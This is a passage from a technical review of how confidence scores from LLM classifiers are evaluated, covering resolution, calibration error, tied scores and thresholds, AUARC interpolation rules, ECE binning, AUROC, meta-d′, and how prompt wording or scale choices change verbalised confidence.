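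The principle also doesn't justify measures that reward many evenly used values. Perfect scores for a classifier that is 80% accurate would have just two values, 1 for the 800 right labels and 0 for the 200 wrong ones. Their entropy would be 0.50 nats and their effective number of levels 1.5, compared with 1.28 nats and 3.3 levels for B, so both measures would rank B above the perfect scores. The variance would rank them correctly, at 0.16 for the perfect scores and 0.0225 for B.

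Weather forecasters who apply the principle to yes/no events do use a measure based on variance. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, divides the standard deviation of the forecasts by that of the outcomes. For calibrated forecasts, this ratio is at most 1 whatever the accuracy, so it accounts for the ceiling. The ratio is 0.075 for A and 0.375 for B. It is also 0.375 for C, because it still doesn't depend on which scores go with right labels.

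Gneiting and colleagues proposed the principle as a conjecture and left open which kind of calibration it needed. Pohle reports that Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 for forecasts that are calibrated at every level. Since real forecasts seldom are, Pohle proposes a replacement that covers all forecasts: reduce calibration error and increase resolution. Pohle still finds sharpness useful because it can be computed from the forecasts alone. For confidence scores, that would help before any labels are checked, but at that stage nobody can know whether the scores are calibrated.

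### Estimating resolution

Measuring resolution requires items with known labels, and enough of them at each score level. If a classifier uses only a few distinct scores, as with most veralised scores, each value can be its own level and the calculation is exact. This method fails if every item has a different score, because each level then holds one item and its accuracy is either 0 or 1. The resolution then equals the uncertainty, as if the scores were perfect, even if they are random numbers with enough decimals to be distinct.

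The usual solution is to group the scores into bins, but this leaves a smaller error of the same kind. Accuracy varies a little between bins by chance, which raises the estimated resolution by about:

uncertainty × (number of bins − 1) ÷ (number of items)

For 1,000 items and an accuracy of 80%, the apparent resolution of random scores is 0.0014 with ten bins and 0.016 with a hundred. The hundred-bin figure is more than three times A's true resolution, so a poor choice of bins could make random scores look more informative than A's. Pohle avoids bins by fitting a smooth curve of outcomes against forecasts.

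Binning also hides variation within each bin. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins to compare verbalised scores with those of a probe that reads the model's activations. For the probe, the three parts of the Brier score add up to within 0.001 of the full score. For the verbalised scores, which vary more within each bin, the sum is off by 0.003 to 0.006. The verbalised scores had lower resolution than the probe's in both model families, so their greater variation within bins did not indicate more information. This comparison concerns variation within bins, not the spread of the whole set of scores.

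### Resolution in real scores

Alves and Vermeersch measured all three parts for several kinds of score on the same task. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, answered 10,705 questions and got about 81% right. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, a test in which the answer is in a given passage. One score came from a probe trained on graded answers, another from asking the model to judge its own answer in a second call, and a third from Laya, a separate model designed to output a probability.

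| Score | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| Second call as judge (13 distinct values) | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| Verbalised with the answer (8 distinct values) | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

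The verbalised scores did well on ECE, but their resolution was the lowest of any real score in the table. The probe had the highest resolution but the worst ECE, and its Brier score was no better than a constant's. The probe is still more useful than the verbalised scores, because calibration is much easier to repair than resolution. Perfect recalibration would lower the probe's Brier score to about 0.09, but the verbalised scores would stay near 0.15.

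The probe's advantage over the verbalised scores more likely comes from its training on thousands of graded answers than from its finer-grained scores. The results are still consistent with the idea that finer-grained scores carry more information, since the probe's scores vary continuously and the verbalised ones have only eight values. Laya and the judge had equal resolution, although the judge used only 13 values. Laya ranked the answers slightly better, with an AUROC 0.03 higher.

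*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast among scores that were all well calibrated. The ECE was 0.036 for verbal confidence, 0.043 for a score based on consensus in the model's behaviour, and 0.037 for one based on its internal activations. The gap between the best and worst ECE was too small to distinguish from chance, but the consensus score had more than twice the resolution of verbal confidence. Because the scores were well calibrated, their variances would probably have differed in the same way. Each score was measured on a different set of questions, which may explain some of the difference.

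### Random scores and token probabilities

The simplest test of spread as a measure of quality is to give it random numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B's labels on their four classification data sets:

| Score | Top-five share | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0.482 | 0.223 |
| Token probability | 0% | 0.623 | 0.283 |
| Verbalised | 92% | 0.661 | 0.235 |

The random scores were as varied as scores can be by top-five share, but their AUROC was about what guessing would give. They also had a lower ECE than either real score, so an analyst who looked only at top-five share and ECE would have chosen the random scores.

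The other two rows are more surprising because verbalised scores ranked the answers better than token probabilities did, despite being far more concentrated by top-five share. On the paper's measure of selective prediction, token probabilities did better, at 0.723 compared with 0.713 for verbalised scores. Neither difference is large, and the top-five share doesn't reflect the crowding of token probabilities near 1.0. The comparison shows that avoiding ties doesn't guarantee better ranking, but it doesn't test the effect of a wider range.

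### More decimals

Another way to get more varied scores is to ask for more digits. Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimals in six combinations of model and data set. In all six, this lowered PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the class probabilities rank positive items above negative ones. It fell from 0.936 to 0.580 for GPT-4o-mini on PubMedQA, and from 0.968 to 0.822 for Llama-3.1-70B on MNLI.

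Noise in the last digits can't explain a fall in PR-AUC to 0.580, though Sun and colleagues conclude that the extra digits are noise. If a model wrote 0.953 or 0.948 where it used to write 0.95, the order would change only among items whose scores were already nearly equal. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.62 to 0.66 on these data sets, which is the share of positive items, so 0.580 is worse than guessing. With the ordinary prompt, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's labels were right, and those labels would give a PR-AUC of about 0.8 or more even without confidence scores.

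The new prompt must therefore have changed something bigger, such as the labels, the first digits of the scores or what the model took the number to mean. For instance, if the model began to write the probability of "yes" instead of its confidence in its answer, the usual conversion would turn its confident "no" answers into high probabilities of "yes". The test is good evidence against this way of asking for decimals, but weaker evidence about whether finer scores could carry more information if the rest of the output stayed the same.

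### Added noise

Sun and colleagues also added small random amounts to the existing verbalised scores. This separates tied items, so the number of distinct values can rise to almost the number of items. Coverage did not change in 17 of the 18 combinations they tested.

A wider spread doesn't by itself make scores more informative. Suppose 400 items share a score of 0.95 and 380 of their labels are right. Adding random noise to the scores splits the items into a higher and a lower half, but each half is still about 95% right. An operator who accepts only the higher half has to review the other 200 items, yet the expected error rate among the accepted items is no lower. The expected AUROC doesn't change either, because it already counts a tie between a right and a wrong label as half, and random noise ranks the right one higher half the time.

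The test might not have shown whether the noise was real information, because Sun and colleagues computed coverage with fixed thresholds about 0.005 apart. If the noise was smaller than that, few items would have crossed a threshold, and coverage would have stayed the same.

Adding noise to forecasts can widen their spread while making them less informative. Pohle gives an example in which a forecaster predicts the sum of a known signal and an unpredictable part, each with a variance of 1. If the forecaster reports the signal exactly, the forecasts have a variance of 1, a resolution of 1 and a mean squared error of 1. Adding noise with a variance of 0.5 raises the forecasts' variance to 1.5, but lowers their resolution to 0.67 and raises the error to 1.5. To recalibrate the noisy forecasts, the forecaster has to move them closer to the average, which reduces their variance to 0.67. A forecaster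 with poorer information should therefore give less varied forecasts.

### Comparisons between models

Spread and information could still be linked in practice, since models whose confidence tracks their errors better might also tend to use more of the scale. Dai and Wang suggest such a link. In their observations, the models with lower entropy tended to have a lower M-ratio, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty.

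Across the paper's six models, entropy has a correlation of 0.50 with M-ratio and 0.51 with AUROC. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with either a moderate negative relationship or a very strong positive one. Leaving out Qwen3-30B lowers the correlation to 0.32. The paper's entropies and AUROCs also conflict with its reported shares, which makes any correlation between entropy and AUROC doubtful.

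Across the 25 combinations of model and data set in Sun and colleagues' results, the number of acceptance levels correlates with PR-AUC at 0.56. The correlation falls to 0.35 without the three near-constant sets of scores from GPT-5-nano, so part of the original figure reflects only that constant scores contain no information. The combinations also share models and data sets, so they aren't 25 independent observations.

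PR-AUC is an imperfect measure of how informative the scores are because it depends heavily on how often the model's labels are right. On MNLI, GPT-4o-mini had only two acceptance levels but a PR-AUC of 0.963, helped by an accuracy of 90%. On PubMedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash had four levels but a PR-AUC of 0.776, with an accuracy of 64%. Stronger models may simply be more accurate and also use a few more values.

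A comparison within one model, using the same items and labels, would avoid this problem. Sun and colleagues made a related comparison by combining ten queries per item. This greatly increased the number of levels but improved the ranking in fewer than half of the cases.

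## What does concentration do to thresholds and evaluation results?

When many scores are tied, an operator can have little choice about how many labels to accept, even if the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Heavy ties also make the usual measures of quality less reliable, and some measures can give better results for a classifier with almost no distinct scores.

### The limit on thresholds

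A threshold has to treat two items with the same score alike, so if the scores have V acceptance levels, at most V thresholds lead to different results, and one of those accepts everything. Classifier A has two levels and classifier B has four:

| Classifier | Threshold | Labels accepted | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 900 | 82.2% |
| A | 0.9 | 1,000 | 80.0% |
| B | 0.95 | 400 | 95.0% |
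| B | 0.8 | 700 | 88.6% |
| B | 0.65 | 900 | 83.3% |
| B | 0.5 | 1,000 | 80.0% |

No threshold gets A to 90% accuracy. B reaches 90% only at a threshold of 0.95, which sends 600 of the 1,000 items to a person.

The software that applies the threshold can also limit the results. Sun and colleagues point out that if it offers only K settings, the operator can reach at most V or K results, whichever is smaller. In their tests, the settings were about 0.005 apart, and GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were so crowded near 1.0 that no setting could accept more than 5% of the items while keeping the error rate at or below 5%. After temperature scaling moved the distinct scores further apart, the same settings could accept 63% to 75%.

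Recalibration using the score alone can't separate true ties, because equal scores stay equal whether or not the formula preserves order. An analyst could correct A's 1.0 to 0.82 and its 0.9 to 0.60, but A would still have only two levels. Separating tied items takes information beyond the score, and sometimes the label is enough. If "positive" labels scored 0.95 are right more often than "negative" ones with that score, recalibrating the two labels separately splits the group.

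### Film reviews at 98% accuracy

Merdjanovska and colleagues show how the limit can affect an operator, using Qwen3-32B's eight distinct scores on the 872 film-review sentences of SST-2. Suppose the operator wants the accepted labels to be at least 98% accurate. One threshold rejects 23.6% of the sentences and gives 97.9% accuracy, 0.1 percentage points short of the target. The next rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7%. No threshold falls between them, so the operator has to review another 16.1% of the data set manually to meet the target.

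The looser threshold accepts the labels of about 667 sentences, of which 14 are wrong, and the stricter one accepts 527, of which seven are wrong. The 140 sentences between them all have the same score, so the operator has to review all of them to catch seven errors.

The example depends a little on luck, since with one fewer error among the 667, the looser threshold would have met the 98% target. But any other target between 97.9% and 98.7% would have required the same 140 reviews.

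### Good ranking with few levels

The 25 combinations of model and data set in Sun and colleagues' study had the same shortage of thresholds, even where the scores ranked items well. Because random scores already get a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive items, the researchers rescaled the measure:

normalised PR-AUC = (PR-AUC − share of positive items) ÷ (1 − share of positive items)

This measure is meant to be 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Verbalised scores averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.95. Yet the median combination had only six acceptance levels, and none had more than 13.

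Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on MNLI ranked items best, with five levels and a PR-AUC of 0.983 before rescaling. Llama-3.1-70B on PubMedQA had the most levels but a lower PR-AUC, 0.948. A classifier can rank items well without allowing fine control over the threshold, because ranking depends on which items get higher scores and control depends on the number of levels.

Accurate labels raise the PR-AUC even if the confidence scores add little, so the average of 0.80 is good evidence about the class probabilities but weaker evidence that a threshold would remove errors.

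### Straight lines and steps

Researchers often use the accuracy-rejection curve to judge a score across all thresholds. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, plotted accuracy on the accepted items against the share of items rejected. The curve starts at the classifier's overall accuracy and, by convention, ends at 100% when everything is rejected. The whole curve matters because the accuracy ranking of two classifiers can change along it. In one of their simulations, a classifier with 87% overall accuracy was less accurate than one with 85% when both rejected half the items.

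The area under the curve, or AUARC, is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Classifier A's curve has only three points:

| Items rejected | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 82.2% |
| 100% | 100% (by convention) |

Computing the area requires a rule for the gaps between the points. Joining them with straight lines gives:

0.1 × (0.800 + 0.822) / 2 + 0.9 × (0.822 + 1) / 2 = 0.901

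Stepwise interpolation instead keeps the accuracy constant until the next threshold:

0.1 × 0.800 + 0.9 × 0.822 = 0.820

The straight lines include results that A can't produce. For example, they put accuracy at 91% when 55% of the items are rejected, but none of A's thresholds gives more than 82.2%. Nearly all the excess comes from the long line between the pile and the conventional end point.

Another option is to assume that the operator rejects tied items in random order and to use the expected accuracy at each step. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, a study of image classifiers, uses this rule for the closely related risk-coverage curve, which plots error rate against the share of items accepted. So do Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, a study of how to find the errors of LLMs that classify a text's stance on an issue. The three rules give these areas for the invented classifiers,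 including C, which assigns B's scores at random:

| Classifier | Straight lines | Steps | Random order within ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.901 | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| B | 0.919 | 0.892 | 0.907 |
| C | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Constant score, 80% accurate | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

With straight lines, a constant score comes within 0.02 of B and does far better than C, even though the constant score and C are equally useless for finding errors.

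Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the choice of rule could reverse a real comparison. They tested five scores from Qwen3-32B and averaged the results over four classification data sets:

| Score | Straight lines (rank) | Steps (rank) | Top-five share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, four replies | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 100% |
| Verbalised | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 92% |
| Verbalised, for the two likeliest labels | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 93% |
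| Verbalised, mean of four replies | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 45% |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0% |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sampling agreement fell from first to last of four. Four replies often agree completely, which puts many items in the top group and leaves a long line to the end point. For example, a top group with 80% of the items and 69% accuracy would alone add 0.124 to the area, about as much as the observed difference of 0.125.

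A constant score would have had a larger straight-line area than any of the five real scores. Random scores had a stepwise area of 0.652, which should be close to the model's overall accuracy, and a constant score with that accuracy has a straight-line area of (1 + 0.652) / 2 = 0.826.

Steps are also biased, because they penalise a score for having few thresholds even if its ranking is good. That bias doesn't explain why sampling agreement came last, because its AUROC, which gives ties half credit, was also the lowest of the five, at 0.573.

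Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation as the standard and warn that random tie-breaking approximates straight-line interpolation. It does so between two thresholds, but inside the top group, rejecting items at random leaves the expected accuracy unchanged. Random tie-breaking therefore removes nearly all of A's excess in the invented example. Stepwise interpolation suits an operator who has to accept or reject a tied group as a whole; otherwise, random tie-breaking is the better fit.

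Evaluation code often ignores tied scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues traced the straight lines in several earlier studies to a general-purpose area function in scikit-learn, a Python library with no dedicated function for the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that the usual formula for the area under this curve assumes no ties. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) breaks ties by input order, which is harmless only if that order is unrelated to correctness. If a file listed A's 740 right labels at 1.0 before the 160 wrong ones, A would appear perfect until it had accepted 740 items.

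Sun and colleagues' ranking results seem to contain the same fault. GPT-5-nano's constant scores have PR-AUCs of 0.812, 0.830 and 0.811 on the three data sets, and its accuracies are 0.623, 0.660 and 0.622. If the model labelled everything positive, these accuracies are also the shares of positive items, and each PR-AUC equals (1 + share) / 2 to within rounding. This is the area under a straight line from a conventional starting point with perfect precision to the only real point on the curve.

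In this study, a constant score therefore gets a normalised PR-AUC of 0.5 instead of 0. The two weakest real sets of scores get about 0.41, which is lower. Replacing the three values of 0.5 with 0 would lower the average by 0.06. The effect on the strongest models is probably small, because their precision at the top score is already high, which leaves little room for a line to add area. The finding that some coarse scores rank well should still hold after the correction, but the average is too high.

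### Calibration error with mostly empty bins

Empty bins have no weight in the ECE, so the result depends only on the few bins that contain scores. If all the scores fall in one bin, the ECE is the gap between the mean score and the overall accuracy. A model whose scores all lie between 0.95 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.98 and an accuracy of 96%, has an ECE of 0.02 with ten bins, even if its scores are unrelated to which labels are right.

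Wide bins also let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. With ten bins, classifier C has an ECE of 0.12 because it is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.65 and 0.5. With two bins, all its scores fall in the upper bin, where the mean score and the accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is 0.

Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, but it can reveal gaps that had cancelled. Dai and Wang recalculated the ECE for the same answers to MMLU questions with different numbers of bins:

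| Model | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 |

Going from ten bins to twenty raised the ECE by about a quarter for both models. With ten bins, the models differ by only 0.033, so comparing one model's ten-bin ECE with the other's twenty-bin ECE could be badly misleading.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides 1,000 items into 11 equal-mass bins to avoid sparse ones. But splitting tied items across such bins can make the measured calibration error too high. Suppose 900 items have a score of 0.95 and exactly 95% of their labels are right, so their calibration error is 0. If the software divides them at random into nine bins of 100, some bins will have 93% accuracy and others 97%, and the average gap between accuracy and score will be between 0.01 and 0.02.

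When a classifier uses only a few confidence values, giving each value its own bin is simpler. This removes the arbitrary bin edges and prevents overconfidence at one value from cancelling underconfidence at another. Very rare values still need merging, because accuracy measured on three or four items is mostly chance.

### AUROC under heavy ties

Unlike the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, AUROC handles ties sensibly. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of right labels accepted against the share of wrong labels accepted. Accepting part of a tied group at random adds right and wrong labels in a fixed proportion on average, which traces a straight line. For a constant score, that line runs from accepting nothing to accepting everything, both of which are possible with any score. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5, the same as random ranking.

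Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, found that most statistical software joins ROC points with straight lines to calculate AUROC, although Merdjanovska and colleagues cite this work for the opposite claim. The exceptions can cause confusion. For the same two-valued predictor, one Stata command gave an AUROC of 0.604 and another, which gives no credit for ties, gave 0.364. Muschelli also objects that the straight lines suggest thresholds that don't exist. This is a good reason not to read thresholds off the lines, but the area under them is still the right measure of expected ranking.

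When many scores are tied, AUROC depends on the few items outside the pile, as it did for the seven small models. In about three-quarters of classifier A's 160,000 pairs of a right and a wrong label, both labels have the same score. Every other pair includes one of the 100 items that scored 0.9. If ten more of those 100 labels had been wrong, and ten fewer in the pile, A's AUROC would have been 0.59 instead of 0.56.

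Small tests make this worse. In a test of 100 items with the same proportions as A's, only ten scores would lie outside the pile, and four of those would be for wrong labels. The 95% margin of error on the AUROC would be about ±0.09, which is larger than the difference between A's AUROC and the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Ties can also hide a real difference between items. In Sabbaghan and Caragea's method, a second LLM rates the evidence for each stance from 0 to 3 without seeing the classifier's label. The risk score is the rating of the strongest rival stance minus the rating of the chosen one, so it has only seven possible values. On 800 texts about Covid-19, about half had the lowest risk score, and when each correctly labeled text was paired with each wrongly labeled one, 21% to 24% of the pairs had tied scores.

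A score based on the second LLM's label probabilities had about 790 distinct values on the same texts, and its AUROC was 0.094 to 0.097 higher than that of the seven-level score. When the seven-level score tied a wrong label with a correct one, the probability-based score ranked the wrong label as riskier 78% to 80% of the time, whereas AUROC gives a tie 50% credit. These pairs accounted for 67% to 73% of the difference in AUROC.

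The two scores came from different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that coarseness alone caused the gap. Averaged over all twelve combinations of model and data set, the seven-level score did about as well as the probabilities, with AUROCs of 0.760 and 0.761.

*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) makes such comparisons more even by grouping continuous scores into five levels before computing their AUROC. This is fair if users will see only five levels, but it discards information that an operator with the exact scores could use.

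### When ties do little harm

A deployed system normally uses one threshold at a time, but the number of available thresholds may still matter, depending on how the operator chooses one. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares three approaches: assigning a penalty to each rejection, limiting the error rate, and limiting the share of items rejected.

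When the operator knows the cost of a review and of a wrong label, tied scores do no harm unless the operator has other information about the items. If a review costs one unit and a wrong label costs ten, the operator should accept any label with less than a 10% chance of being wrong. Items with the same score have the same estimated chance of being wrong, so they all get the same decision. B's operator would accept the labels at 0.95 and review the rest, and extra thresholds would not change those decisions.

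When an operator must limit errors or reviews, the ideal cut-off can fall inside a group of tied scores, as it did with the film reviews. The operator can then split the group at random. Accepting 118 of the 140 tied sentences would give 645 accepted labels with about 12.9 expected errors, or 98% accuracy. This rejects only 26% of the sentences, compared with 39.7% at the strict threshold and 28.1% with a finer score that Merdjanovska and colleagues built from token probabilities. The film-review example is therefore good evidence against rigid thresholds but weak evidence for finer scores.

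Random splitting controls the number of reviews but doesn't target them better. Suppose reviewers can check 300 of the 1,000 items. With A's scores, they would check the 100 items at 0.9 and a random 200 from the pile, and find about 76 errors. With B's scores, they would check the items at 0.5 and 0.65 and find 120 errors. Random splitting also meets an error limit only on average, and it may be hard to defend where people can appeal, because two cases with the same label and score get different treatment.

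The position of the pile also matters, because an operator who reviews only the riskiest items may never reach a pile of low-risk ones. On the Covid-19 texts, an operator who reviewed the riskiest 30% of items would see none of the lowest-risk half. Over all twelve combinations, reviewing the riskiest 20% of items found 44.4% of the errors with Sabbaghan and Caragea's seven-level score and 42.8% with the much finer probabilities.

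Fine control also helps little without enough labelled items to choose a threshold reliably. Gogulapati considered only 21 candidate thresholds for each score, although the scores were continuous, and accepted a threshold only if a statistical upper bound on its error rate was below the target. With a 5% target and 1,000 labelled images, the best score accepted 84.8% of the test images, and only 2.05% of those were wrong. The error rate was well below the target because the bound had to allow for chance.

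The film-review thresholds would fail a similar check. The strict threshold produced seven errors in 527 labels, an observed error rate of 1.3%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.5%, so this result doesn't establish 98% accuracy on new reviews. For the looser threshold, the bound is about 3.3%. An operator who needs a firm guarantee would have to label more reviews before adding a threshold between these two could make much difference.

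## Can a different prompt or scale produce more useful scores?

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, because it needs no training and no access to token probabilities. A new prompt can affect the spread, calibration and ranking of the scores separately, and it can also change the labels. The ten-category prompt severely degraded the answers of five small models, and the request for three decimals may have had a similar effect, so any comparison of prompts should also report accuracy.

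Dai and Wang tested whether the usual 0–100 scale is part of the problem. They put the same questions to the same models with scales that ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The prompt always described the lowest value as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty. To compare the scales, they converted each score to the range from 0 to 1:

converted score = (score − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

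A score of 19 on the 0–20 scale becomes 0.95. Each model's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between the scales, so any differences come from the confidence scores. The main measure in these experiments is meta-d′ ("meta d-prime"), which comes from psychology.

### What meta-d′ measures

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, explain the measure for tasks with two labels. It assumes that each item gives the classifier some amount of evidence, and that this evidence follows one bell curve for positive items and another for negative ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

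d′ = z(share of positive items labelled positive) − z(share of negative items labelled positive)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If a classifier labels 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones "positive", its d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

The same evidence should determine the confidence score, since items far from the dividing line are clearer. A classifier with a higher d′ therefore tends to have a higher AUROC even if it is no better at judging its own answers. Meta-d′ corrects for this by measuring the d′ that an ideal judge of the evidence would need to produce the observed confidence scores. The ratio meta-d′ ÷ d′, or M-ratio, is 1 when the scores reflect all the evidence behind the labels and 0 when they reflect none. With a meta-d′ of 1.92, the classifier above would have an M-ratio of 0.75.

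Servajean and Servajean asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium for a label and a confidence from 1 to 5 on three two-label tasks, including SST-2. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9, while the M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly between tasks. On tasks like these, the M-ratio works as intended, separating how well a model's confidence tracks its correctness from how well it does the task.

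Dai and Wang's questions have no such two-way decision, because the answer is one of several options or a number. Their paper instead computes d′ from the confidence scores:

d′ = z(share of right answers scored above a threshold) − z(share of wrong answers scored above it)

The formulas for d′ and meta-d′ differ only in the threshold. The paper uses what it calls the model's own decision criterion for d′, and 0.9 or 0.95 for meta-d′. If the thresholds were equal, the M-ratio would be exactly 1 for any model.

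*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same objection to using the M-ratio for open-ended questions. When correctness replaces the two-way decision, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of right and wrong answers at each score level, which keeps their ratio near 1 by construction. Earlier versions of the paper used the M-ratio, but the July 2026 version replaces it with a measure of how much the scores reduce uncertainty about correctness. This measure ranked the paper's four models in the same order as AUROC.

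Cacioli (2026) also found, in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, that the M-ratio depends on "format", which there means numerical precision. The study ran Llama 3 8B on 3,000 trivia questions at 16-bit precision and in a compressed version. The M-ratio for arts and literature was 1.54 at 16 bits and 0.61 after compression. The rankings of four subject areas by M-ratio were uncorrelated between the two versions, while the rankings by AUROC were identical. The study covers one model and four subject areas, and its questions are open-ended, so the later objection applies to it too. The result is a reason to prefer AUROC, but it doesn't show how changing the prompt or scale affects the M-ratio.

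### A scale of 0–20 against 0–100

Dai and Wang report better results with 0–20 than with 0–100 for every model. These are averages over their three question sets:

| Model | Meta-d′: 0–100 | Meta-d′: 0–20 | M-ratio: 0–100 | M-ratio: 0–20 | ECE: 0–100 | ECE: 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.42 | 1.52 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
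| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.65 | 1.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.52 | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.51 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.22 | 1.34 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.40 | 1.48 | 0.71 | 0.79 | – | – |

The shortest scale, 0–5, had the lowest meta-d′ for all seven models.

The scores also spread out more. On MMLU, the reported entropy rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits for GPT-5.2 and from 1.95 to 3.02 bits for Llama 4 Maverick, even though the scale has 21 values instead of 101. The paper's entropies are not reliable, but the increase is large.

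The evidence for better calibration is weaker than it looks in the table, which uses equal-width bins for ECE. With equal-mass bins, the ECE on MMLU fell by only 0.003 for both GPT-5.2 and Maverick, so most of the apparent gain for these two models depends on the binning.

It is harder to tell whether the ranking improved, because the paper gives AUROCs only for the 0–100 scale. Meta-d′ is a poor substitute because its fixed threshold divides the scores differently on each scale, which could change meta-d′ even if the ranking stayed the same. At a threshold of 0.9, any score from 91 to 100 counts as high on the 0–100 scale, but only 19 and 20 do on the 0–20 scale, and only 5 does on the 0–5 scale.

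The figures also look doubtful. Dividing each meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives a d′ between 1.8 and 2.0 for every model on every scale. A d′ computed from the confidence scores should change when the scale changes those scores, and one computed from the answers should differ between Qwen3-30B, which was right 68% of the time, and GPT-5.2, which was right 81% of the time. Like the AUROCs, the meta-d′ values also conflict with the reported shares. Gemini 3.1 Pro's meta-d′ of 1.48 on MMLU would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.85 under the bell-curve assumption, but so many of its scores are 100 that its AUROC can be at most about 0.59.

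A 0–20 scale is easy to try and probably does no harm, but this study doesn't show that it makes scores more informative. In the closest test on classification, Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced a 0–100 scale with a 0–9 scale, and selective prediction barely changed.

### Raised and odd ranges

Raising the lower end of the scale doesn't spread the scores out. Dai and Wang found little change with a range of 20–100. With a range of 60–100, the M-ratio fell by 0.16 to 0.23 for the six main models, and the ECE rose by 0.04 to 0.08. The scores also became more crowded, and the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's scores covered about 3 points, down from 12.4.

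Unusual score ranges were meant to make models give fewer round numbers, and they partly did. On a scale of 0–73, the share of GPT-5.2's scores that were multiples of five fell from 94% to 77%, but the M-ratios of the six models also fell, by 0.06 to 0.09. Even a change from 0–100 to 0–97 lowered every M-ratio by 0.02.

The narrowest odd range, 3–38, raised the entropy for all six models but lowered their M-ratios by 0.18 to 0.24. If these figures are right, the prompt made the scores more varied but less informative. Confusion about the range is a likely cause, since 9% to 21% of the scores fell clearly outside it.

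### Wording

In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared 17 prompts on 11 models and ten question sets. The models, which included Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But they help explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether verbalised scores were calibrated. Two research groups had used different prompts, and when Yang and colleagues ran both prompts on the same models, one gave clearly better calibration, especially on large models.

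Yang and colleagues' basic prompt asked for a percentage that measures "how confident you are in your answer". Another prompt asked for "the probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that your answer is correct". For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, asking for a probability brought the largest improvement of any prompt. One plausible reason is that "confident" can describe a feeling or a tone as well as a chance of being right, and a model trained on human text will have seen all these uses. The second prompt names exactly the quantity that calibration checks. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

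Larger models improved most with a prompt that combined three parts: a request for a "best guess" and its probability, an instruction to consider the difficulty of the task and the limits of the model's knowledge, and five worked examples with confidences of 47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%. With this prompt, their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7 percentage points. The examples may have helped by showing that low and unrounded scores were acceptable.

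The same prompt made the small models' scores worse. A small model may fail to follow a long instruction, or copy the examples instead of learning from them. Gemma 1.1 2B, the smallest model in the study, copied the example scores so often that few usable replies remained after the researchers removed the copies.

Yang and colleagues didn't report AUROC, but they computed resolution. It was low for most models because the scores stayed concentrated, and the combined prompt raised it only marginally. The prompt therefore did more to bring the scores closer to average accuracy than to separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o was a partial exception, since the combined prompt gave visibly different score distributions for its right and wrong answers.

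More recent tests suggest that simple rephrasing now matters little:

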